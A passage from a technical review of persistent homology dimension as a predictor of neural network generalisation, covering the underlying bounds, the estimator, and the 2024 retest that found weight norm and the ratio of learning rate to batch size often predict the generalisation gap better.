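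The p-value understates the evidence for a difference in this layer, because the advantage of correct over fixed random labels was never close to zero, ranging from 1.31 to 1.99 across the seeds. It is less clear whether the difference extends to the whole network. In the fourth hidden layer, the averages were 5.22 for correct labels and 5.13 for fixed random ones, and by the end of training the order had reversed, with values of 4.62 and 6.03. The fifth layer showed a smaller reversal.

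A simpler statistic, the effective rank of the third-layer points, also separates the groups. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the points spread. At the end of training it was 110.8 with correct labels and about 119 with either kind of random labels, and it varied by about half a unit between seeds.

Topological features from the first five epochs identified the type of labels 60.0% of the time, compared with 66.7% for ordinary diagnostics. The loss alone is enough to identify the networks with correct labels, since by epoch 5 it was 0.28 for them and 2.30 for both random groups. Identifying those networks by their loss and guessing between the other two types would also give 66.7% accuracy on average. The difficult part is therefore telling the two random types apart, and the topological features gave no measurable help with that.

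Telling networks trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones is also a different task from predicting the generalisation gap. The group with the highest H1 had the middle gap, and the group with the widest gap had the middle H1. Gogulapati did not test whether H1 ranks networks that all train on correct labels. His five such networks share an architecture and differ only in their seed, and their test accuracies run from 89.10% to 89.65%. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.3 points, so the networks' true order is uncertain. Such a test would need networks trained on correct labels with different widths, depths and learning rates, and a wider range of gaps.

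## The persistent homology dimension of a training trajectory

The persistent homology dimension (PH dimension) describes the training trajectory, and a published theorem uses it to bound the generalisation gap of every network on that trajectory. The measures in the last three sections summarise a network's weights, and no theorem relates any of them to the gap.

### The dimension of a path

The box dimension of a set measures how quickly the maximum number of non-overlapping balls centred in the set grows as the balls shrink. Let N(δ) be this number for balls of radius δ. The box dimension is the limit of log N(δ) / log(1/δ) as δ approaches 0. This section uses the upper box dimension, which is the highest value the ratio keeps approaching if it never settles to a limit. Halving the radius doubles N for a line segment and quadruples it for a filled square, so their dimensions are 1 and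 2. The Cantor set is what remains of a segment after removing its middle third and endlessly repeating this on each remaining piece. Dividing the radius by 3 only doubles N for this set, so its dimension is log 2 / log 3, about 0.63.

The path of an optimiser can have a fractional dimension too. Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, model stochastic gradient descent as a continuous-time random process that mostly wanders but sometimes makes a large jump. The tail index, a number between 0 and 2, is lower when large jumps are more common. In the simplest processes of this kind, the dimension of the path equals the tail index. An index of 2 gives Brownian motion, the continuous version of an ordinary random walk. With a lower index, the path wanders in one place, jumps, and wanders again, which leaves tight clusters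 of points.

Şimşekli and colleagues argue that a low-dimensional path contains few substantially different networks, however many weights each one has. Suppose we choose N networks before seeing the training data, and the loss on any example lies between 0 and B. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, the test loss of each of these networks exceeds its training loss by at most B√(log(N/γ)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of training examples. This bound depends on N only through log N. With 50,000 examples, B = 1 and γ = 0.05, increasing N from a million to a trillion raises the bound from 0.013 to 0.018.

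A trajectory contains infinitely many networks if time is continuous, but finitely many small balls of radius δ can cover it. If nearby weights give nearby losses, bounding the generalisation gap at the centre of each ball is enough to bound it along the whole trajectory. The number of balls is about (1/δ)^*d*, where *d* is the box dimension of the trajectory, so its logarithm is about *d* log(1/δ). The resulting bound therefore depends on *d*, where classical bounds depend on the number of weights.

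Şimşekli and colleagues tested this on VGG networks, which are convolutional image classifiers, with 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 to 20 million weights. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and batch sizes, estimated a tail index for each layer from the last epoch, and used the largest. The gap in accuracy rose with this index. The 4-layer network had the fewest weights but the highest index and the widest gap. Some estimates exceeded 2, the maximum the theory allows, and Şimşekli and colleagues attribute this to their estimator. The method also requires the optimiser to behave like the assumed random process near a minimum. Birdal and colleagues avoid this requirement by estimating the dimension from the points of the trajectory.

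### Spanning trees and box dimension

The H0 PH dimension of a set is the smallest power alpha for which the lifetime sum stays below some fixed limit for every finite subset. For example, a *k* × *k* grid of evenly spaced points spanning a unit square has a minimum spanning tree with *k*² − 1 edges, each of length 1/(*k* − 1).

| Alpha | 11 × 11 points | 101 × 101 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 102 |
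| 2 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.0102 |

As the grid on the square becomes finer, the sum grows without limit at alpha 1 and settles near 1 at alpha 2, which is the square's dimension. For the straight path in the section on testing measures, the change from growing to settling came at alpha 1.

Birdal and colleagues rely on a theorem that the H0 PH dimension of any bounded set of weight vectors equals its box dimension. *The minimal spanning tree and the upper box dimension*, by Kozma, Lotker and Stupp, provides the main step by proving the equality for minimal spanning trees in every metric space. One half of the proof uses the centres of N(δ) disjoint balls. These centres are at least δ apart, so the tree that joins them has N(δ) − 1 edges of length δ or more, and the lifetime sum is at least (N(δ) − 1)δ^alpha. If alpha is below the box dimension, this bound grows without limit as δ shrinks.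 The other half places a ball of radius δ/3 at one end of every tree edge longer than δ. These balls are also disjoint, so a tree on a set of low box dimension can't have many long edges, and the lifetime sum stays bounded when alpha exceeds the dimension.

For loops, Schweinhart (2018) proves the equality in *Persistent Homology and the Upper Box Dimension* only for subsets of the plane whose box dimension exceeds 1.5. H0 is therefore the natural choice for trajectories with millions of coordinates, and it is also much quicker to compute.

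### The bound

Let W be the set of all weight vectors on the trajectory. Birdal and colleagues prove that, for large enough *n* and with probability at least 1 − γ, every *w* in W satisfies

|R(*w*) − R̂(*w*)| ≤ 2B √( [ (dim W + 1) · (log *n*L²)² + log(7M/γ) ] / *n* )

The symbols are:

- R(*w*) is the expected loss of the network on unseen data and R̂(*w*) is its average training loss, so the left side is the generalisation gap measured in loss.
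- dim W is the H0 PH dimension of the trajectory.
- *n* is the number of training examples.
- B is the largest value the loss can take.
- L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Moving the weights by a distance *r* changes the loss on any example by at most L*r*.
- M measures how strongly the trajectory depends on the training examples. It is 1 if they are independent and larger otherwise.
- γ is the probability that the bound fails.

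With *n* = 50,000, B = 1, L = 1, M = 1 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 0.17 for a dimension of 2 and 0.19 for a dimension of 3. These limits are useful, but the choices of L and M are generous. Raising L to 1,000 increases the bound for dimension 2 to 0.38, and L can be far larger than that in practice. *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions* (Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli, 2023) cites a result that L typically grows exponentially with depth in fully connected networks. The usual cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class, has no maximum, so B does not exist without some form of clipping.

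M is the least understood quantity in the bound. It is needed because the trajectory depends on the training data, so the list of networks in the covering argument can't be fixed before the data are drawn. In the example with dimension 2 and L = 1, the M term exceeds the dimension term once log M passes about 346. Nobody knows whether log M stays below that value in real training. Leroux and colleagues describe such dependence terms as essentially intractable for stochastic gradient descent and Adam on deep networks. If M varied more between training runs than the dimension did, the bound would give no reason to expect the dimension to predict which runs generalise better.

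The bound is also only an upper bound. A low dimension limits the gap if the other terms are small, but a high dimension does not imply a wide gap. Dupuis and colleagues prove a lower bound for a fixed set of networks, but note that it may be negative, in which case it gives no information.

Unlike Şimşekli and colleagues, Birdal and colleagues don't need the random process or a regularity condition that requires the path to be about equally dense everywhere at every small scale. They still assume a bounded, Lipschitz loss and limited dependence on the data. Şimşekli and colleagues introduced the dependence condition and acknowledge that it is hard to verify in practice. After publication, they had to correct the statement and proof of the theorem containing it.

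### From lifetime sums to a dimension

Computing the limit over all finite collections of points is impossible, so Birdal and colleagues estimate the dimension from the growth of the lifetime sum. For a set of dimension *d*, the sum over *n* points grows no faster than about *n*^(1 − alpha/*d*). (From here on, *n* counts sampled points of the trajectory instead of training examples.) On logarithmic axes, this is a line of slope *m* = 1 − alpha/*d*, and solving for the dimension gives *d* = alpha/(1 − *m*). The procedure is:

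1. Train the network until it converges, then keep training and save the weights after every step.
2. Pick *n* of the saved weight vectors at random and compute the H0 lifetimes from their distances.
3. Raise each lifetime to the power alpha and add them up.
4. Repeat with larger values of *n*.
5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the sum against the logarithm of *n*, and convert its slope into a dimension.

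Birdal and colleagues use alpha = 1, assuming that the dimension is above 1. Suppose the sums are 10, 14.1, 20 and 28.3 for 100, 200, 400 and 800 points. Each doubling of the number of points multiplies the sum by about 1.41, the square root of 2, so the slope on a log-log plot is 0.5 and the dimension is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

A random walk would produce these sums. In a space of many dimensions, the distance between two points on a random walk grows as the square root of the number of steps between them. If *n* points are sampled from *K* steps, neighbouring points are about *K*/*n* steps apart, so each of the *n* − 1 edges has a length of about √(*K*/*n*). The sum is then about √(*Kn*), which gives a slope of 0.5. A path that drifts steadily in one direction has the same total length however many points are sampled, so its slope is 0 and its dimension is 1. If the optimiser instead bounces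 around a minimum, points far apart in time are hardly farther apart in space than points close in time. All the edges then have similar lengths, so the sum grows almost in proportion to *n* and the slope approaches 1.

Multiplying every distance by the same number raises or lowers the line without tilting it. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, or on whether the filtration uses distances or ball radii. Small errors in the slope matter much more:

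| True slope | Dimension | Estimate if the slope is 0.02 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.08 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 3.57 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 33.3 |

An error of this size is easy to make. If the last of the four sums above were 29.7 instead of 28.3, or 5% too large, the fitted slope would rise by 0.02. The estimator is therefore fairly precise for trajectories that resemble random walks and unreliable for those that bounce around a minimum. This error alone can give a few runs with slopes near 1 very high estimated dimensions.

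The theorem also gives only an upper limit on how fast the sum grows. If the slope is below that limit, the estimate is below the true dimension. The bound depends on the true dimension, so a low estimate does not imply a small bound. *Fractal Dimension and the Persistent Homology of Random Geometric Complexes* (2018) proves a matching lower limit for random samples, but under the regularity condition that Birdal and colleagues set out to avoid.

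### A finite set has dimension zero

A recorded trajectory is a finite set of points, so its box dimension is 0. Once the balls are smaller than the gaps between the points, N(δ) stops growing while log(1/δ) keeps rising. Joining successive points with straight lines would not help, because a path made of finitely many line segments has dimension 1. Dupuis and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the recorded points as an approximation to an unseen continuous path. Later bounds use the lifetime sum itself, which is meaningful for a finite trajectory.

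The estimate therefore describes how the points are spread over a narrow range of scales. Dupuis and colleagues compute sums for between 1,000 and 5,000 points. Between those two sample sizes, the typical distance between neighbouring points changes by a factor of only √5, about 2.2, for a random walk, and by a factor of 1.5 for a set of dimension 4.

Jaquette and Schweinhart (2019), in *Fractal Dimension Estimation with Persistent Homology*, tested the method on fractals of known dimension. The H0 estimates were about as accurate as those of the established correlation dimension, and better than those from box counting. The short lifetimes, which most applications of persistent homology discard as noise, carry the information about dimension. They also warn that the spread of estimates between repeated samples does not show how far the estimates are from the true value. They cite a family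 of smooth curves that become increasingly wrinkled as a parameter changes. Each curve has dimension 1, but at any given resolution some of them look like fractals.

Birdal and colleagues checked their estimator on simulated random processes in 128 dimensions, using 100 to 1,500 points from processes whose true dimension was known to be between 1 and 2. The estimates approached the true values as points were added, with a slight upward bias. All the estimators they compared overestimated the dimension when there were few points. Varying alpha from 0.5 to 2.5 produced a U-shaped curve of estimates, and the best alpha depended on the true dimension, which is unknown for a real network. Most of their estimates for real networks used only 200 points, near the lower end of the simulated range.

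### Experiments with Euclidean distance

Birdal and colleagues trained AlexNet (an early convolutional image classifier), a nine-layer convolutional network, and fully connected networks of five and seven layers. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and batch sizes of 64, 100 and 128. They estimated the PH dimension from the last 1,000 iterates (saved weight vectors) for AlexNet and the last 200 for the other networks. Networks with a lower PH dimension tended to have higher test accuracy and a smaller generalisation gap. On AlexNet, the pattern also held for Adam and RMSProp, optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight.

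For AlexNet trained with stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-100, Kendall's tau between the persistent homology dimension and the generalisation gap was 0.933 at batch size 64, 0.357 at 100 and 0.733 at 128, with an average p-value of 0.0157. Fixing the batch size removes it as a confounder but leaves the learning rate as the setting that varies within each group. Any quantity that rises or falls steadily with the learning rate could score equally well, and Birdal and colleagues do not report how well the learning rate alone ranks the same networks. The unexplained drop to 0.357 at batch size 100 also suggests that the correlation depends on a few networks.

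They then used the dimension to influence training. At each step, the regulariser estimates the PH dimension of a sliding window of recent iterates, such as the last 50, and adds it to the training loss. This is possible because the lifetimes are distances between weight vectors and the slope of a fitted line is a smooth function of them, so the optimiser can compute how a change in the current weights would change the estimate. Birdal and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a batch size of 128. They measured these dimensions with and without the regulariser:

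| Learning rate | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| 0.0025 | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| 0.005 | 3.54 | 3.30 |
| 0.0075 | 3.67 | 3.43 |
| 0.01 | 4.20 | 3.75 |

The regulariser lowered the dimension at every learning rate and raised test accuracy, most of all where the unregularised network did badly. Over ten trials, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant at every learning rate except 0.01, where the dimension fell most, so a larger fall in dimension did not bring a clearer improvement. Where training had gone badly, the regulariser may have helped the network fit its training data, which would raise test accuracy without narrowing the generalisation gap. Birdal and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and compare the regulariser only with training without it.

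The table is also relevant to the explanation in terms of large jumps, because all ten dimensions exceed 2, the highest value possible for the wandering and jumping processes in the simulations. Birdal and colleagues use such a process to interpret their results, though their bound does not require it. Dimensions between 3 and 4 fit better with an optimiser that is repeatedly pulled back towards a minimum. Without the regulariser, the dimension rises steadily with the learning rate, so a comparison across learning rates has to separate the effect of the dimension from that of the learning rate.

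### Measuring distance by the loss

The distance between two weight vectors can be a poor guide to how differently the networks behave. The rescaling of a ReLU network described in the section on neural persistence moves the weights a long way without changing a single prediction. Dupuis and colleagues therefore replace Euclidean distance with the average difference in loss on the training examples:

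ρ(*w*, *w*′) = (1/*n*) Σ |ℓ(*w*, *z*ᵢ) − ℓ(*w*′, *z*ᵢ)|

Here ℓ(*w*, *z*ᵢ) is the loss of the network with weights *w* on training example *z*ᵢ, and *n* is the number of training examples. Suppose that, on two training examples, one network has losses of 0.1 and 0.5 while another has 0.5 and 0.1. Both have an average loss of 0.3, but the distance between them is 0.4 because their losses differ by 0.4 on each example. Two networks with the same loss on every example are at distance 0 even if their weights differ. Dupuis and colleagues prove that the H0 PH dimension still equals the box dimension for distances of this kind, so the same estimator applies.

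This removes the Lipschitz constant L from the bound. With Euclidean distance, the covering argument needs L to bound how much a small change in the weights can change the loss. With the new distance, networks in the same ball have similar training losses by definition. Dupuis and colleagues require the loss to be continuous and bounded, plus a technical condition on the coverings. For a set of networks fixed in advance, the bound has roughly the form √((dim W · log(1/δ) + log(1/γ))/*n*) + δ, where δ is a small radius. If the loss is Lipschitz, the loss-based dimension is at most the Euclidean one, and the older type of bound follows as a special case.

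For real trajectories, which depend on the data, this improvement complicates the term that accounts for that dependence, because the distance now depends on the training examples too. Dupuis and colleagues recover a simpler term by assuming that removing one training example barely changes the coverings. The bound may then shrink more slowly as the training set grows, for instance as 1/*n*^(1/3) instead of 1/√*n*. At 50,000 examples, these rates give 0.027 and 0.0045 respectively. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) restores the faster rate with the same dimension, under a different assumption about how the estimates converge. Neither approach makes the dependence term computable. Dupuis and colleagues plotted the part of their bound that they could compute, and it correlated with the generalisation gap but was offset from it.

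Saving the losses takes less memory than saving the weights. For a network with 11.7 million weights, 5,000 iterates fill about 234 gigabytes, while their losses on 50,000 examples fill about 1 gigabyte. But computing the losses means running the whole training set through the network 5,000 times, which takes as many forward passes as 5,000 epochs of training. Dupuis and colleagues found that a random 40% of the examples gave almost the same dimension, but using that subset still takes as many forward passes as 2,000 epochs.

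### Results with the loss-based distance

Dupuis and colleagues trained networks on a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes, using ten random seeds in every experiment except the one with AlexNet. The fully connected networks had hidden layers of 200 neurons and were trained either to classify MNIST digits or to predict California house prices. For house prices, the generalisation gap is a difference in loss instead of accuracy. The table compares the two distances by Spearman's rho and by Ψ, the average of Kendall's tau over groups in which only one setting varies.

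| Network and data | Rho, Euclidean | Rho, loss-based | Ψ, Euclidean | Ψ, loss-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, housing | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The loss-based distance does better in every row, and the gain is large for the seven-layer housing network. On MNIST, the differences in Ψ are smaller than the variation between seeds (0.04 to 0.08). Tan and colleagues reproduced the housing and MNIST results but found a negative correlation for the loss-based dimension on AlexNet.

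For the classifiers, the table uses the gap in accuracy, whereas the bound concerns the gap in loss. Dupuis and colleagues computed distances from cross-entropy rather than accuracy, because a network's right and wrong answers form a list of zeros and ones. There are only finitely many such lists, so the dimension would be 0. When they also measured the gap in cross-entropy, the new distance lost its advantage for the five-layer MNIST network, with a rho of 0.73 against 0.76 for Euclidean distance, but kept it for the seven-layer network, at 0.90 against 0.86. The experiments therefore test the bound least directly for the classifiers, where the correlations with the accuracy gap are strongest.

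Only the learning rate and batch size varied within each row, so the results do not show whether the dimension can rank networks of different depth or width. Ψ separates the effects of these two settings, but it would also be high if the dimension and the generalisation gap both depended on the settings and had no direct link to each other.

The results also depend on when the recording starts. Recording began once the MNIST networks classified every training image correctly, and once the housing networks' training loss changed by less than 0.5% between checks 2,000 steps apart. Dupuis and colleagues note that if a regression network trains for too long, the points may hardly move and their geometry may become trivial. Stopping too early is also a problem. They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with four learning rates and four batch sizes, and computed the distances from 2,000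 iterates and 5% of the training examples. The correlation was strong among the networks that reached at least 98% training accuracy, but those that had not converged did not follow the same pattern. An engineer would therefore need to train every network to near-perfect training accuracy before using the dimension to compare settings.

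## The 2024 retest of the PH dimension

The learning rate and batch size may explain the strong correlations that Dupuis and colleagues found between the PH dimension and the generalisation gap. Tan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) repeated the experiments to test how much of the correlation these settings explain. They also compared networks that generalise differently for other reasons.

### The same grid with simpler rivals

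Tan and colleagues kept the original code, networks, datasets and six-by-six grid of learning rates and batch sizes. For the classifiers, the learning rates ran from 0.005 to 0.1 and the batch sizes from 32 to 256. They trained 360 fully connected networks in each experiment, with ten seeds per combination, but only 36 AlexNet networks, with one seed per combination.

The researchers trained the networks with plain stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate, without dropout, weight decay or batch normalisation, to meet the theory's assumptions. After each network converged, they recorded another 5,000 steps and used them to estimate both the Euclidean and the loss-based PH dimension.

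The retest adds two predictors that take little compute, the norm of the final weights and the ratio of learning rate to batch size. This ratio roughly determines how noisy the optimiser's steps are. The table shows each quantity's Spearman correlation with the generalisation gap.

| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
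| 5 layers, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

On the housing and MNIST data, both dimensions predicted generalisation about as well as in the original experiments. But the weight norm had a stronger correlation than either dimension in every row of the table. For the three classifiers, the ratio of learning rate to batch size ranked the networks by generalisation almost perfectly.

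A larger norm went with a wider generalisation gap on the housing data and a narrower one on the image data, so an engineer with a new task would not know which to expect. The Euclidean dimension correlated positively with the gap in all five rows, as the theory predicts. The ratio of learning rate to batch size predicted the gap poorly on the housing data, where both dimensions did much better. Some other combination of learning rate and batch size could still explain the housing correlations.

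### The reversal on AlexNet

For the loss-based dimension on AlexNet, Dupuis and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.93, but Tan and colleagues found −0.31. Several of Tan and colleagues' runs with high learning rates had very high dimensions and small gaps. They could not explain why such runs did not appear in the original experiments, since all their own networks reached 100% training accuracy.

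One or two stray runs could not have caused the reversal. If all 36 networks were in perfect order and some of those with the smallest gaps then jumped to the highest dimensions, about 12 would have to jump to bring the correlation down to −0.33. That is as many networks as there are at two of the six learning rates.

The estimator may be partly responsible, since a small error in the fitted slope can produce a very high dimension. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues checked how stable the estimates were by training networks for 15,000 steps after convergence and estimating the dimension separately from each block of 5,000. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the estimates from the first and last blocks.

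| Network and data | Euclidean | Loss-based |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, housing | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The average values changed by less than 8% in every case, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the ordering is consistent. That conclusion seems too strong for the loss-based dimension on AlexNet, where the two orderings were almost unrelated. If the order of the networks depends on which 5,000 steps are recorded, neither 0.93 nor −0.31 reliably estimates how well the dimension predicts the generalisation gap, especially with one seed per setting.

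### Removing the learning rate

Tan and colleagues then analysed each batch size separately, with 60 fully connected networks in each group (six learning rates with ten seeds each). For each group, they computed the partial correlation between the PH dimension and the generalisation gap given the learning rate, and used a permutation test to check whether it differed from zero at the 5% significance level. They did not include AlexNet, which had only six networks per batch size.

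The table counts the six batch sizes by the result of the test on the partial Spearman correlation.

| Network and data | Distance | Positive | Negative | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, housing | Euclidean | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| | Loss-based | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 layers, housing | Euclidean | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| | Loss-based | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | Euclidean | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| | Loss-based | 3 | 0 | 3 |
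| 7 layers, MNIST | Euclidean | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| | Loss-based | 6 | 0 | 0 |

For the Euclidean dimension, 16 of the 24 partial correlations were not significant, so the learning rate could explain most of the original correlation. For the loss-based dimension, only seven were not significant, and Tan and colleagues suggest that it may be the better measure.

The signs of the correlations weaken this conclusion. The permutation test detects any correlation other than zero, but the theory predicts a positive one. On the housing data, seven of the eight significant correlations for the loss-based dimension were negative. The strongest was −0.82, for seven-layer networks with a batch size of 200. After controlling for the learning rate, a higher dimension there went with a smaller gap, even though the correlation across the whole grid was 0.67. The case for the loss-based dimension therefore rests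 on MNIST, where every significant correlation was positive. Even there, the correlation in the seven-layer networks fell from 0.82 at a batch size of 32 to 0.30 at 256.

The partial correlation may also not remove all of the learning rate's influence. In her doctoral thesis, García-Redondo, one of the researchers, describes the regression step as linear (García-Redondo (2025), in *Topological Invariants for Data*). If the gap or the dimension varies nonlinearly with the learning rate, a linear regression leaves part of the effect, which could create a partial correlation of either sign.

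### Networks that differ only in their seed

The conditional independence test avoids this problem by comparing networks with the same learning rate and batch size. For each batch size, Tan and colleagues computed the conditional mutual information between the dimension and the generalisation gap, given the learning rate. They then shuffled the values among the ten networks in each group, which differ only in their seed, and checked whether the original mutual information was unusually high compared with the shuffled results.

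Two depths, two distances and six batch sizes gave 24 tests for each dataset. The dimension and the gap were related in 20 of the 24 tests on the housing data but in only 4 on MNIST, when about one would be expected by chance. The MNIST correlations of 0.67 to 0.88 therefore seem to come mostly from differences between settings. Among MNIST networks with identical settings, the dimension gave little or no detectable information about which seed generalised better.

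Tan and colleagues say that the dimension and the generalisation gap may be causally linked on the housing data. But mutual information doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative, and most of the significant partial correlations on the same networks were negative. If the dimension affects the gap there, the effect may often be the opposite of what the theory predicts. The seed also determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, either of which could change both the dimension and the gap.

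The MNIST result has a different weakness, since failing to find a relationship does not show that none exists. Estimates of the Euclidean dimension from two blocks of the same five-layer MNIST trajectory had a correlation of only 0.45, so much of the variation between seeds is probably noise. MNIST networks also have small generalisation gaps, and the differences between seeds are smaller still. The test could therefore have missed a weak link between dimension and gap, though an engineer would not be able to use such a link.

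### Starting from random labels

The grid cannot fully separate the dimension from the learning rate, so Tan and colleagues also compared networks with the same settings but different starting points. They used adversarial initialisation, a method that Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas published in 2020. A network first trains on the training images with fixed random labels until it fits them all, then trains from those weights in the ordinary way with the true labels. The resulting network fits the true labels but generalises worse than one that started from random weights.

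If the PH dimension tracks the generalisation gap, it should be higher for these networks. The researchers compared the two kinds of starting point on three combinations of network and data, all with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128. García-Redondo reports 30 seeds for the five-layer MNIST network and AlexNet, and 20 for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network and data | Gap after random labels | Both dimensions after random labels |
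|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, MNIST | wider | lower |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | wider | lower |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | wider | higher |

Using either dimension to choose between the two MNIST networks, or between the two small convolutional networks, would usually select the one that generalises worse. On AlexNet, both dimensions identified the network that generalises better. The dataset alone can't explain the difference, since AlexNet and the small convolutional network were trained on the same images. Tan and colleagues looked for a pattern but found none. AlexNet was also the one architecture where the loss-based dimension had failed on the grid, so success with one kind of variation is little evidence of success with another.

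These failures count against using the PH dimension alone as a predictor, but they do not contradict the theorem of Birdal and colleagues. The theorem's bound also contains a term for how strongly the trajectory depends on the training examples, and the random-label phase uses the same training images. A trajectory that starts from weights that have memorised those images probably depends on them more, and a larger dependence term would allow a large generalisation gap even when the dimension is low.

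### Varying the width

In the last experiment, Tan and colleagues trained the small convolutional network on CIFAR-100 at a range of widths. As such networks get wider, their test accuracy often rises, falls and then rises again. Nakkiran and colleagues described this pattern in 2021 and called it model-wise double descent, because the test error descends twice. The fall usually occurs around the width at which the network can first fit all its training data.

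The test accuracy showed double descent, but the generalisation gap changed in only one direction until the width multiplier, which scales the number of channels in every convolutional layer, reached 16. Neither dimension tracked the gap over this range. The Euclidean dimension showed the same double descent as the test accuracy, while the loss-based dimension was unstable and varied widely between seeds.

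Test accuracy and the generalisation gap did not track each other here because some widths never reached 100% training accuracy. Tan and colleagues therefore stopped every run after 250,000 steps. Supporters of the PH dimension could reasonably blame incomplete training for the failure. Dupuis and colleagues had already found that unconverged networks did not follow the usual pattern, and at least some of these networks had not converged. The experiment used three seeds and one learning rate. Restricting the comparison to widths that fit the training data would show whether the failure comes from width or from incomplete training.

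García-Redondo suggests that the Euclidean dimension may reflect training behaviour instead of generalisation, though she calls this speculative. The idea fits the other results. An optimiser's movement after the network reaches 100% accuracy depends on the learning rate, the batch size and how easily the network fits its data. Each of these can be related to the generalisation gap in some experiments but not in others.

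### Why theory and experiment might disagree

Tan and colleagues propose that the learning rate affects the dimension by shaping the cloud of recorded points. Their AlexNet results support this. The Euclidean dimension has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap, and the ratio of learning rate to batch size has one of −0.98, so the dimension must have fallen as the ratio rose, with a correlation between −0.73 and −0.94. In the LeNet-5 experiment of Birdal and colleagues, which kept the batch size fixed, the dimension rose with the learning rate. The effect is strong in both experiments but runs in opposite directions, so no single correction for the learning rate would work for every network.

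Second, they propose that the theorem's dependence term may outweigh the dimension. The newer bounds express this term as the mutual information between the training data and the trajectory. García-Redondo writes the bound with the mutual information added to the dimension under a square root, leaving out constants. If the dimension is 2, the mutual information is 100 and the remaining term is 3, doubling the dimension raises the bound by about 1%, while doubling the mutual information raises it by about 40%.

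Nobody can compute the real value, and *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) says it may even be infinite. The proposal is therefore plausible but hard to test, and it could be used to explain any failure of the dimension after the fact. If the proposal is right, the bound also can't explain why the dimension sometimes does correlate with the gap, because the dimension barely matters in it.

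The estimate may also differ from the box dimension in the theorem. Tan and colleagues point out that Jaquette and Schweinhart found a different dimension for each power alpha on fractals that come from chaotic systems. If an optimiser near a minimum behaves like such a system, the dimension at alpha = 1 is one of many. Tan and colleagues suggest definitions of dimension that account for how often the optimiser visits each region, and models that let the dimension vary across the trajectory.

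### Limits of the retest

To stay within the theory, the retest leaves out batch normalisation, momentum and falling learning rates. Most image classifiers use at least one of these, so the retest can't show how the dimension behaves in ordinary practice. The learning rates and batch sizes come from Dupuis and colleagues, who probably chose them so that the networks would converge in a reasonable time. A wider grid might strengthen or weaken the correlations.

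The loss-based dimension took most of the computing time, which limited the number of runs, and AlexNet had a single seed in the grid. A June 2025 talk on the work of Tan and colleagues lists wider ranges of settings, larger networks and other topological measures as future work. The thesis reports the same experiments, with no new runs.

### A later test by proposers of the measure

No one seems to have published a reply to the retest. The survey by Leroux and colleagues covers the PH dimension and the theory behind it but does not cite the retest. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does not cite it either, although the paper tests the same two dimensions. Its co-authors include Birdal and Şimşekli, who helped to develop the approach.

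Their smallest experiment trained a three-layer network on MNIST, with 12,960 weights and 16 neurons in each hidden layer, at five learning rates and five batch sizes. Neither the Euclidean nor the loss-based dimension captured how the networks generalised. Tuci and colleagues link the failure to the edge of stability, where the learning rate is so large that steps overshoot in the most sharply curved directions while the loss still falls over time. A simpler possible explanation is that a network this small may not be able to fit all 60,000 training images, as the dimension had already failed on networks that had not converged.

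The results were better for a five-layer network with 200 neurons per hidden layer, the same architecture as in the 2024 grid. The researchers estimated the dimension once from the last 5,000 steps of training and once from 5,000 further steps. The estimate from the last training steps had the highest Kendall correlation with the gap of any measure, averaged over groups in which only one setting varied. Over the whole grid, the sharpness dimension, a new measure that Tuci and colleagues propose, did better. It uses the curvature of the loss to estimate in how many directions a training step spreads nearby weight vectors apart before contraction in the other directions outweighs the spreading.

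They also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on Wikipedia text with three optimisers. The PH dimension was informative in some settings, but less consistently than the sharpness dimension. These experiments extend the evidence beyond small image classifiers and plain stochastic gradient descent. However, the comparisons include neither the weight norm nor the ratio of learning rate to batch size, the two predictors that did best on image data in 2024. They can therefore show which geometric measure ranks the networks better, but not whether any of them predicts generalisation better than the settings the engineer chose.

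## Lifetime sums and magnitude of a training trajectory

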